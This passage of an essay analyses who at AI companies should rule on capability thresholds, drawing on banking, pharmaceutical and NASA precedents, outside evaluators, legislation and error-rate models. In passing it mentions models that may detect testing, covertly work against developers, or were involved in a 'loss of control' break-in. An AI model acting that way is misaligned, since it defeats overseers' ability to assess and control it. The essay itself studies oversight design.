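This is a correlation. A cautious bank might both avoid risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer making it safer. There is some support for this explanation, because banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls in later years and hadn't strengthened them more than other banks had. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing each bank with itself over time, and by predicting each bank's controls from what other banks of similar size had done after 1998. The correlation held in both tests, which makes a causal effect more plausible, but they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

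The evidence also doesn't show whether the risk officer or the board mattered more. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a risk officer who was well paid relative to the chief executive. Over the longer period, only the officer's relative pay predicted lower tail risk, and that link disappeared in comparisons of the same bank over time.

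*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether banks' performance was related to whom their risk officer reported to. The study covered 372 banks but had data on reporting lines for only about 85, mostly larger ones. It measured performance by share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and by return on equity over 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the study's other measures of risk management showed no significant link with performance.

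This suggests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose reporting line version 2.2 of the policy didn't specify, should report to the board. But the finding is another correlation, from one crisis, and Aebi and colleagues couldn't reliably rule out that well-run banks chose this reporting line more often. It also concerns whom the officer reports to, not who makes the final decision. The researchers add that a strong risk officer may reduce a bank's returns in good years, when competitors profit from taking more risk. An AI company's officer could likewise seem to reduce its returns for as long as nothing went wrong.

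### Why banks with independent boards did worse

The evidence on independent directors seems to contradict the case for giving a board more power. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 large financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns between January 2007 and September 2008. Martins and Mateus found the same pattern among 72 listed European banks, and it also held for boards whose members were busy elsewhere.

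Erkens and colleagues found no sign that firms with independent boards had taken more risk before the crisis, as measured by each firm's estimated chance of default and the volatility of its shares, so recklessness does not seem to explain their poor returns. But these firms raised more money by selling new shares during the crisis. When the researchers left out every firm that had done so, the link between independent boards and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

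Selling new shares in a crisis can hurt existing shareholders even if it makes a bank safer. Suppose a bank owes its lenders 100, and its assets will turn out to be worth either 120 or 80, with equal probability. On average, the lenders will get 90 and the shareholders 10. If new investors put in 10, the assets will be worth either 130 or 90. The lenders will then get 95 on average, and the old and new shareholders together 15. The new investors will want shares worth the 10 they paid, which leaves the old shareholders with 5, because the other 5 they had has gone to the lenders.

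So the independent boards may have accepted a loss for shareholders to protect other people, as an AI company's board should. Firms that raised more capital were also less likely to drop off the stock exchange during the crisis than similar firms. These are correlations too, and Erkens and colleagues warn that they didn't study how much risk or new capital would have been best. But the result shows that share returns are a poor way to judge directors whose job includes protecting outsiders. If an AI company's shares fell after its board rejected a clearance, that wouldn't show the board was wrong.

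Erkens and colleagues found more risk-taking before the crisis at firms where institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, owned more of the shares. At Anthropic, the voting rights of the founders and the trust limit how far such investors could push the company to take more risk.

### The person who releases a batch of medicine

European law gives one named person the job of deciding whether each batch of a medicine can leave the factory. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, usually an employee, with a relevant degree and practical experience in testing medicines. Before a batch is released, a Qualified Person must certify that the batch complies with the law and with the terms on which regulators approved the medicine. Qualified Persons who neglect this duty can face disciplinary proceedings and suspension.

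The law doesn't prevent the company from dismissing its Qualified Person, but the company must tell the regulator about the change, and immediately if the replacement is unexpected. An executive who dismissed a Qualified Person for refusing to give way would therefore draw the regulator's attention. Anthropic's policy has no comparable requirement for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

An AI company's officer could have a similar personal duty, and a penalty for wrongly clearing a model would make that officer more careful. The executive in the earlier example counts only a tenth of the harm and so has a cut-off of 33%. To lower that to 4.8%, the penalty would have to feel as bad to the executive as 18 units of harm, on a scale where a needless declaration counts as 1. If the authorities discovered only one wrong clearance in ten, it would have to feel as bad as 180. No realistic fine or suspension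 is likely to be that severe. The law would also probably punish neglect rather than an honest mistake, as it does for company directors who fail to oversee a danger.

A Qualified Person also has an easier question. A tablet has a specified strength and purity that a laboratory can measure, so the Qualified Person compares the batch with a standard that other people have set. Someone who rules on an AI model often has to decide what the standard means before applying it. The approach therefore suits the parts of a determination that have clear answers, such as whether staff ran every required test and reported all the results.

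### Committees that monitor drug trials

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug and who is in the comparison group. The company sponsoring the trial doesn't see the results for each group either, so that nobody can bias the results. A data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company, sees each group's results while the trial is running and watches for signs that the drug is killing people. The committee can advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides.

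In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, versus 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap at least that large would appear only about 1% of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so immediately. The company's executives had promoted the drug to investors two days earlier.

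Pfizer could have refused, but it would have had to justify itself to regulators, to the ethics committees that oversee trials, and perhaps in court. A monitoring committee's advice can therefore carry nearly as much weight as a decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only makes recommendations, but the chief executive could reject one without anyone outside the company finding out.

Monitoring committees have another advantage over the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI because their members see the evidence before executives do. Directors at the two companies receive results that staff have already interpreted and executives have already discussed. Committee members aren't perfectly independent, since the sponsor usually chooses and pays them. But they have other careers, and the sponsor can't shape a result it hasn't seen.

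Few AI tests resemble a drug trial. The closest is probably Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. An outside committee could have compared the scores with and without the model as it would compare two groups of patients. But the participants only wrote plans, so the committee would still have had to judge how much a better plan raises the chance of an actual attack, whereas a drug trial's monitoring committee can count deaths. Even so, monitoring committees usually treat a preset stopping point as guidance, not as an automatic rule. Anthropic's executives used their 2.8-fold mark in much the same way when they declined to clear Opus 4.

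### Expertise, reporting lines, protection and data

The people in these cases differ in more than how much they know.

| Role | Expertise | Reports to | Protection from dismissal | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Detailed knowledge of the seals | Thiokol's managers | None beyond an ordinary employee's | Direct |
| NASA's technical authority, as recommended | Engineering | NASA headquarters | Separate funding | Direct, with its own analysis |
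| Bank's chief risk officer | Financial risk | Chief executive or board | Varies by bank | Direct, but partly dependent on traders |
| Qualified Person | Science and testing | Company management | Regulator learns of a replacement | Batch records and test results |
| Data monitoring committee | Medicine and statistics | Trial's sponsor, as outside advisers | Careers elsewhere | Results the sponsor can't see |

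Thiokol had plenty of expertise on the night before the launch, but its engineers had no way to reach Moore or Aldrich except through managers who disagreed with them. Giving the final decision to better-qualified people at the top would not have changed that. The bank studies also suggest that the reporting line matters, but their evidence is weaker because they can't separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the kind of bank that chooses it.

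Protection from dismissal matters most when the person deciding works for the company. Members of a monitoring committee can give unwelcome advice and keep their jobs, because they work for hospitals and universities. Boisjoly had no such security, and he told the Rogers Commission that he accepted managers' right to decide once they had heard an engineer's view. An AI company's safety staff are in a similar position. Even if they feel free to speak, they may think they shouldn't appeal a manager's decision to someone more senior.

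### Standards and regulators

These industries all have measurements that AI companies often lack. Laboratories can test a batch of tablets, trial staff can count deaths, and banks have to report their capital and losses. An AI threshold may instead depend on whether a model could replace a specialist or has sped up research. Banks and drug companies also have regulators who can inspect their records and punish them, but no regulator has to approve an AI company's decision that its model hasn't crossed a threshold.

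People can still dispute what a numerical limit means, as they did before the Challenger launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the booster was fit for use only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero.

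NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joint itself. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing to create one "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights without it. He treated the lack of a rule as a reason to go ahead. Executives at an AI company could reason the same way about a dangerous ability that their framework doesn't mention, or about ambiguous wording like the wording OpenAI cited in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

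## What outside reviewers and legal duties add

Directors and trustees learn about a model mostly from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check. Outside reviewers can give them a second account of what the model can do. If that account is good enough, it matters much less who decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

The model in the earlier example has a 15% chance of having crossed a threshold. A director with a cut-off of 4.8% declares it over the threshold, while an executive with a cut-off of 33% clears it. An outside reviewer's test could settle their disagreement. If the reviewer raises an alarm about 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of models that haven't, an alarm would raise the probability of a crossing to 59%, which is above both cut-offs, and a clean result would lower it to 3.8%, which is below both.

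A weaker reviewer, who raises an alarm about 50% of models that have crossed the threshold and 20% of those that haven't, moves the probability to 31% with an alarm or 9.9% without one. Both figures lie between the two cut-offs, so the director and the executive still disagree. An independent reviewer doesn't help much if they can't see enough to be accurate.

METR's study of automated research at Anthropic illustrates how much access matters. Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that data on unreleased models ruled this out. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

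### Government tests before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before companies release them. In August 2024 the US center, under an earlier name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Taxpayers fund the tests, and the companies don't choose the testers. But the agreements are voluntary. The testers give their findings to the company and sometimes publish a summary, and the company decides how to respond.

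Government testers may also know classified facts about weapons that company staff can't access. This is most useful for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, because whoever decides whether a model has crossed it must know what a well-funded team could already do without the model. OpenAI says outside assessments protect it against "self-confirmation" and help inform its deployment decisions, so they are evidence for the decision but don't replace it.

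Testing just before release can come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

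### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, but the trust must now approve its choices. The policy says reviewers should know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest, and it promises them a version of the report with few or no redactions. The reviewers publish their assessment, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt it. In February, Anthropic's models didn't yet require outside review, so it began with pilots.

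METR carried out several of these. When it reviewed a pilot report in 2025, METR could read existing internal documents, send Anthropic written questions and interview key employees. Directors could do the same, but few would know which documents to ask for.

METR later reviewed the February 2026 report's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the report's major claims on three counts, including whether the report gave enough information to support them. Much of the evidence was private, including Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) published both its original review and the update, which anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review may therefore have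 affected the written argument, but Opus 4.6 remained cleared.

METR's review of the August report found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the research threshold. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of those models. The same day, Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that the threshold was met. The timing suggests that the review influenced Anthropic, but it may only have hastened a decision that was coming anyway.

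### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, admitting evaluators is the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that the company will carry out alone.

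Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may question the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

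Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute publicly.
- In the third, which METR occupies, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

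SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so its work bears directly on a capability threshold. It needs Anthropic's permission to make its findings public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Accenture, a consulting company, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while the nonprofits in talks about pilots would use their own funds. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators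 shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does have such business with Anthropic, since the two already run a joint business group.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
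- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings.

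*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Press reports support this conclusion. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

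OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. It said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot, although Altman himself said evaluators would get "employee-like access".

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove a finding because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential condition. But Apollo Research can't publish anything it learned from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. The confirmation requirement matters most for a researcher's private doubts about a clearance, which are hard to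 establish independently.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to outside assessors. Before signing these agreements, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, says that Korbak and Mikita Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an assessor would learn less from frightened staff whatever the reason for the dismissals.

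OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They may reveal abilities that OpenAI's tests missed, but none is explicitly meant to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Directors who wanted a second opinion on a decision to clear a model would still have to commission one.

### Annual audits

An audit usually checks whether a company followed its rules, not whether its models are dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for such an audit about once a year. These audits are cheap and their questions have clear answers, but a company that carelessly cleared a model would still pass if it had all the right paperwork.

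Timing also limits what an annual audit can do. If rulings are spread evenly through the year and the audit comes at the end, the average ruling is six months old when the auditor reviews it. So an audit is better at improving the next year's procedure than at correcting a decision about a model already in use.

| Outside review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What reviewers can do if they disagree |
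|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Government, with the company's consent | Taxpayers | Tell the company, and sometimes publish |
| Review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Varies by reviewer | Publish their own assessment |
| Embedded evaluation | Anthropic or OpenAI | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits use their own funds in pilots at Anthropic | Publish, subject to redactions and, for some, approval |
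| Annual procedural review, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Report a missed procedure |

In every row of the table, the company's executives still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Directors do have some legal reason to act on findings that reach them, because knowingly ignoring a warning risks breaching their duty of oversight under Delaware law.

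### What the law says about who is responsible

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most specific about roles inside the company. Signing it is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It divides responsibility for "systemic risk", which includes the dangers behind most capability thresholds, into four parts:

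- *Oversight* goes to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company means a board committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership*, meaning the actual management of the risk, goes to senior executives who run activities such as research and product development.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run those activities.
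- *Assurance* means giving the overseers "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that the process is adequate.

A company meets the Code's requirement on responsibility if it assigns the roles this way, to the extent its risks call for it. This fits a system in which executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and a board committee oversees them. The Code doesn't require the board to make that decision, but it gives a reason not to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer who also runs research.

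The Code also generally requires signatories to let qualified independent evaluators test a covered model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they clear a model, but it can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

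California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets companies choose who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches, among other things, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A company can write that its chief executive makes every determination, but it then has to follow that rule, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, the bad publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

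A less noticed provision of SB 53 could do more for directors. It requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. The law therefore gives directors a way to hear the doubts of people who test models, although a quarterly report could arrive long after the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

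New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", though those people needn't have been the ones who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's model of published frameworks. The law also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

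Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Illinois addresses independent audits in SB 315. How much audits help with threshold rulings depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would accept the framework's definition of a threshold, however loosely the company had worded it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Companies are meant to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves them a lot of room, because an auditor may examine procedures while an evaluator tests models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards the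 accord. Those assessments begin with alignment and safeguards, so a company can apparently claim to be honouring the accord before any outsider has examined its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Public authorities have mostly acted after something went wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits like this could make executives more careful about clearing future models, but a court won't rule in time to affect the decision that led to the suit.

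### Should outsiders make the ruling?

Letting outside experts decide seems natural if they can be both informed and independent. METR's researchers were willing to say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold before the company said so, and they lose no share value by saying it. There are four main objections to letting outside experts decide, some stronger than others.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a real drawback of publishing, but a poor reason to keep the decision inside the company, because an outsider can read the evidence privately and publish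 only a yes or a no. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk despite the redactions. Directors and trustees can also read an unredacted report, since they already have to keep the company's secrets.

**Capacity** is a much more serious problem. METR's study took eleven weeks, so a team working at that pace could answer four or five such questions a year. OpenAI's thresholds alone can raise sixty if it tests ten models. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement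 they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Outsiders could rule on a few close cases, especially if the safeguards stayed on while they worked, but at present they couldn't rule on everything.

Companies can capture their reviewers, because they choose them and some reviewers want more work from them. Suppose five reviewers all put the chance of a crossing at 15%, but have cut-offs of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. Three would declare the threshold crossed and two would clear the model. A company that knows their records can get clearance by picking one of those two. The more power reviewers have, the more a company gains from choosing a lenient one, so outsiders whose advice now seems frank might become less frank if their decisions were final. Having someone else choose and pay the reviewers would remove most of this problem. A company could also try to buy a reviewer. Mowshowitz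 relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Executives could still blame an evaluator that wrongly cleared a model, even though the evaluator has no power to fix the safeguards and probably couldn't pay for the damage. A private evaluator also isn't accountable to the public. A government regulator would answer to the public through legislators and courts, and it could hire staff with money that no AI company controls. But it would need enough expertise to find the flaw in a long technical argument, and it would have to work fast enough to keep up with several companies' models.

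OpenAI's latest proposal, made on 30 November by Altman and Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, calls for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that an agreement would still have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

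## Ways to divide the decision

A company can divide the decision between bodies such as the executives and the board. It can let either one declare on its own that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can require both to agree. Which rule it chooses can matter more than how good either body's judgement is.

### How two sets of errors combine

Suppose executives miss 30% of the models that have crossed a threshold and raise a false alarm on 5% of those that haven't. Suppose the board, which knows less, misses 40% and raises false alarms on 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates at any company. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the board is no more likely to misjudge a model that the executives misjudged than one they judged correctly.

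If either body can declare a crossing on its own, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. Both correctly clear a safe model 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 14.5%. If both must agree, they catch only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of dangerous models and miss the other 58%, but they raise false alarms on only 0.5% of safe models.

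*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation that accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any one unit can approve it. A rule that every decision-maker must agree before a model is cleared is a hierarchy in this sense. It lets fewer bad models through than a polyarchy would, but holds back more good ones.

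The table shows how several rules perform on 100 models, 15 of which have crossed the threshold. As before, a missed crossing carries a penalty of 20 and a needless declaration a penalty of 1.

| Rule | Crossings missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives decide alone | 30% | 5% | 94 |
| Executives decide, and the board rechecks one clearance in five and may reverse it | 26.4% | 6.9% | 85 |
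| Board decides on its own judgement | 40% | 10% | 129 |
| Either may declare, and only agreement can clear | 12% | 14.5% | 48 |
| Both must agree to declare | 58% | 0.5% | 174 |
| Trust decides when executives and board disagree | 30.4% | 1.9% | 93 |

"Executives recommend and the board approves" could be either the best or the worst rule in the table, depending on what the board must approve. The two bodies miss 12% of crossings if the board must approve clearances and 58% if it must approve declarations. If it must approve both, the result depends on whether the safeguards are on or off while the two bodies disagree. A safety framework that requires "board approval" therefore omits the most important part of the rule if it doesn't specify which decisions need approval and, when both do, whether safeguards stay on during a disagreement.

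Once both bodies have ruled, letting either one declare a threshold crossed gives the same result as requiring both to clear the model. The two rules differ when directors don't act, as do a board's right to approve and its right to reverse. A board that can only reverse clearances, and rechecks one in five of them, lowers the miss rate by less than four percentage points.

The last row of the table assumes that trustees judge models as well as the board does. As a tie-breaker, the trust mostly reduces false alarms. It catches some crossings that the executives missed, but it also sides with the board in some cases where the executives were right to worry, and these effects nearly cancel out. A trust would do more good if its powers were limited to keeping safeguards on or ordering another test.

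Disagreement among experts is a better trigger for involving the trust than disagreement between executives and directors. Executives and directors who read the same report will often agree even when both are wrong, and the trustees will then never hear of the case. When Anthropic's testers and an outside evaluator reach different conclusions about a model, the trustees should learn of it even if every executive and director favours clearance.

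Adding more deciders can reduce the loss further, up to a point. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) argues that enough fallible deciders, arranged in the right way, could make perfect decisions if each did better than chance, but that cost prevents this. Simply giving more bodies the right to declare a crossing is a crude arrangement. In the example, a third body as good as the board lowers the loss from 48 to 34, and a fourth lowers it to 32. A fifth raises it to 34 again because the company would then raise false alarms on 38% of its safe models.

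### When the board reads only management's report

The 12% miss rate depends on the errors being independent, and they won't be if the board relies on a report from management. Suppose that, of 100 models over the threshold, executives miss 30. In 25 of these cases, the testers failed to bring out the dangerous ability, so the report contains no sign of it. In the other five, the evidence is in the report but the executives misjudged it.

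Suppose executives miss 30 of 100 crossings, 25 because the evidence never reached the report and five because they misjudged it. A board that reads only this report will miss the same 25. If its overall miss rate is 40%, it also misses 15 of the 75 crossings that do show up in the report, or one in five, so it will catch about four of the five that the executives misjudged. The two bodies together therefore miss about 26%, rather than the 12% expected if their misses were independent. If all 30 of the executives' misses came from evidence that never reached the report, the joint rate would be 30%, the same as for the executives alone.

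The company would then be worse off with a second decider. The board would still raise false alarms on at least 10% of safe models, compared with the executives' 5%, without catching any more crossings. So a second decider is useful mainly when it has evidence the first one didn't, such as a test by an outside evaluator chosen by the board. Reading the executives' report more carefully can catch only errors of interpretation.

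### Three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, already divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, shows how an AI company could do the same:

- The *first line* builds the products and manages their risks. At an AI company it runs from the leaders of individual research projects up to the executives in charge of research or products.
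- The *second line* supports the first line and challenges it. It includes the risk and compliance teams and usually a chief risk officer, who reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.
- The *third line* is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

For capability thresholds, the second line in this system would challenge the evidence, and the third would check the quality of that challenge. Neither would have to make the ruling. In Schuett's scheme, compliance staff belong to the second line only if they have no power to decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't fit neatly, because the officer shares in the ruling and so can't also be its independent critic. Anthropic could fix this by having someone else write the criticism, as its Alignment Stress Testing team did for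 Claude Opus 4.

Internal audit would help most with the board's dependence on management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells them how much to trust that report. An auditor could find that staff never tested for a particular ability, or that the people who built a model also interpreted its results. Schuett also suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones. If their predictions are poor, directors will know not to rely much on a single reassuring score.

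There is little evidence that this system works. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal audit professionals who knew the system said their organisation followed it, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured managers' perceptions rather than actual changes in risk.

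Critics of the three lines also point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this. A board that reads only management's report has the same weakness. An auditor would need access to the raw test results, not just the paperwork, to notice the omission.

An audit also takes time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks and cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Reviewing every model would take between a third and a half of the time between releases. It makes more sense to audit the procedure regularly and keep rapid reviews for cases where something has gone wrong, such as a release without the required approvals.

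Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, and of how the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because companies rarely change their lines of authority. But they can miss practical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had lists of known risks and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 breach, yet it didn't fix the flaw that attackers used. An AI company could likewise have a perfect escalation procedure but a test that doesn't detect the ability it is meant to measure.

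### What a board risk committee would do

Schuett observed in 2023 that the leading AI developers didn't seem to have risk committees on their boards. Anthropic and OpenAI now have safety committees. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law journal article, proposes requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives each risk an owner, has the board oversee senior management's decisions about risk, and adds an audit function shielded from peer pressure.

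The White House accord resembles the three lines of defence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes an internal team that checks the company's controls and an independent board committee that oversees reports from that team and from the outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories will aim to have such a committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. A company could meet that target without showing the committee any of its decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

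These committees would mainly oversee a process, which is a sensible job for directors with limited time. If a committee also takes part in individual rulings, there must be a rule for when executives need its agreement. The error rates above suggest that executives should need the committee's agreement to clear a doubtful model, but not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Declaring quickly and clearing slowly

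Requiring two approvals to clear a model need not delay the urgent decision, which is declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards stay on until the company clears the model, an executive can declare a crossing without waiting for the board, and the slower review delays only the clearance.

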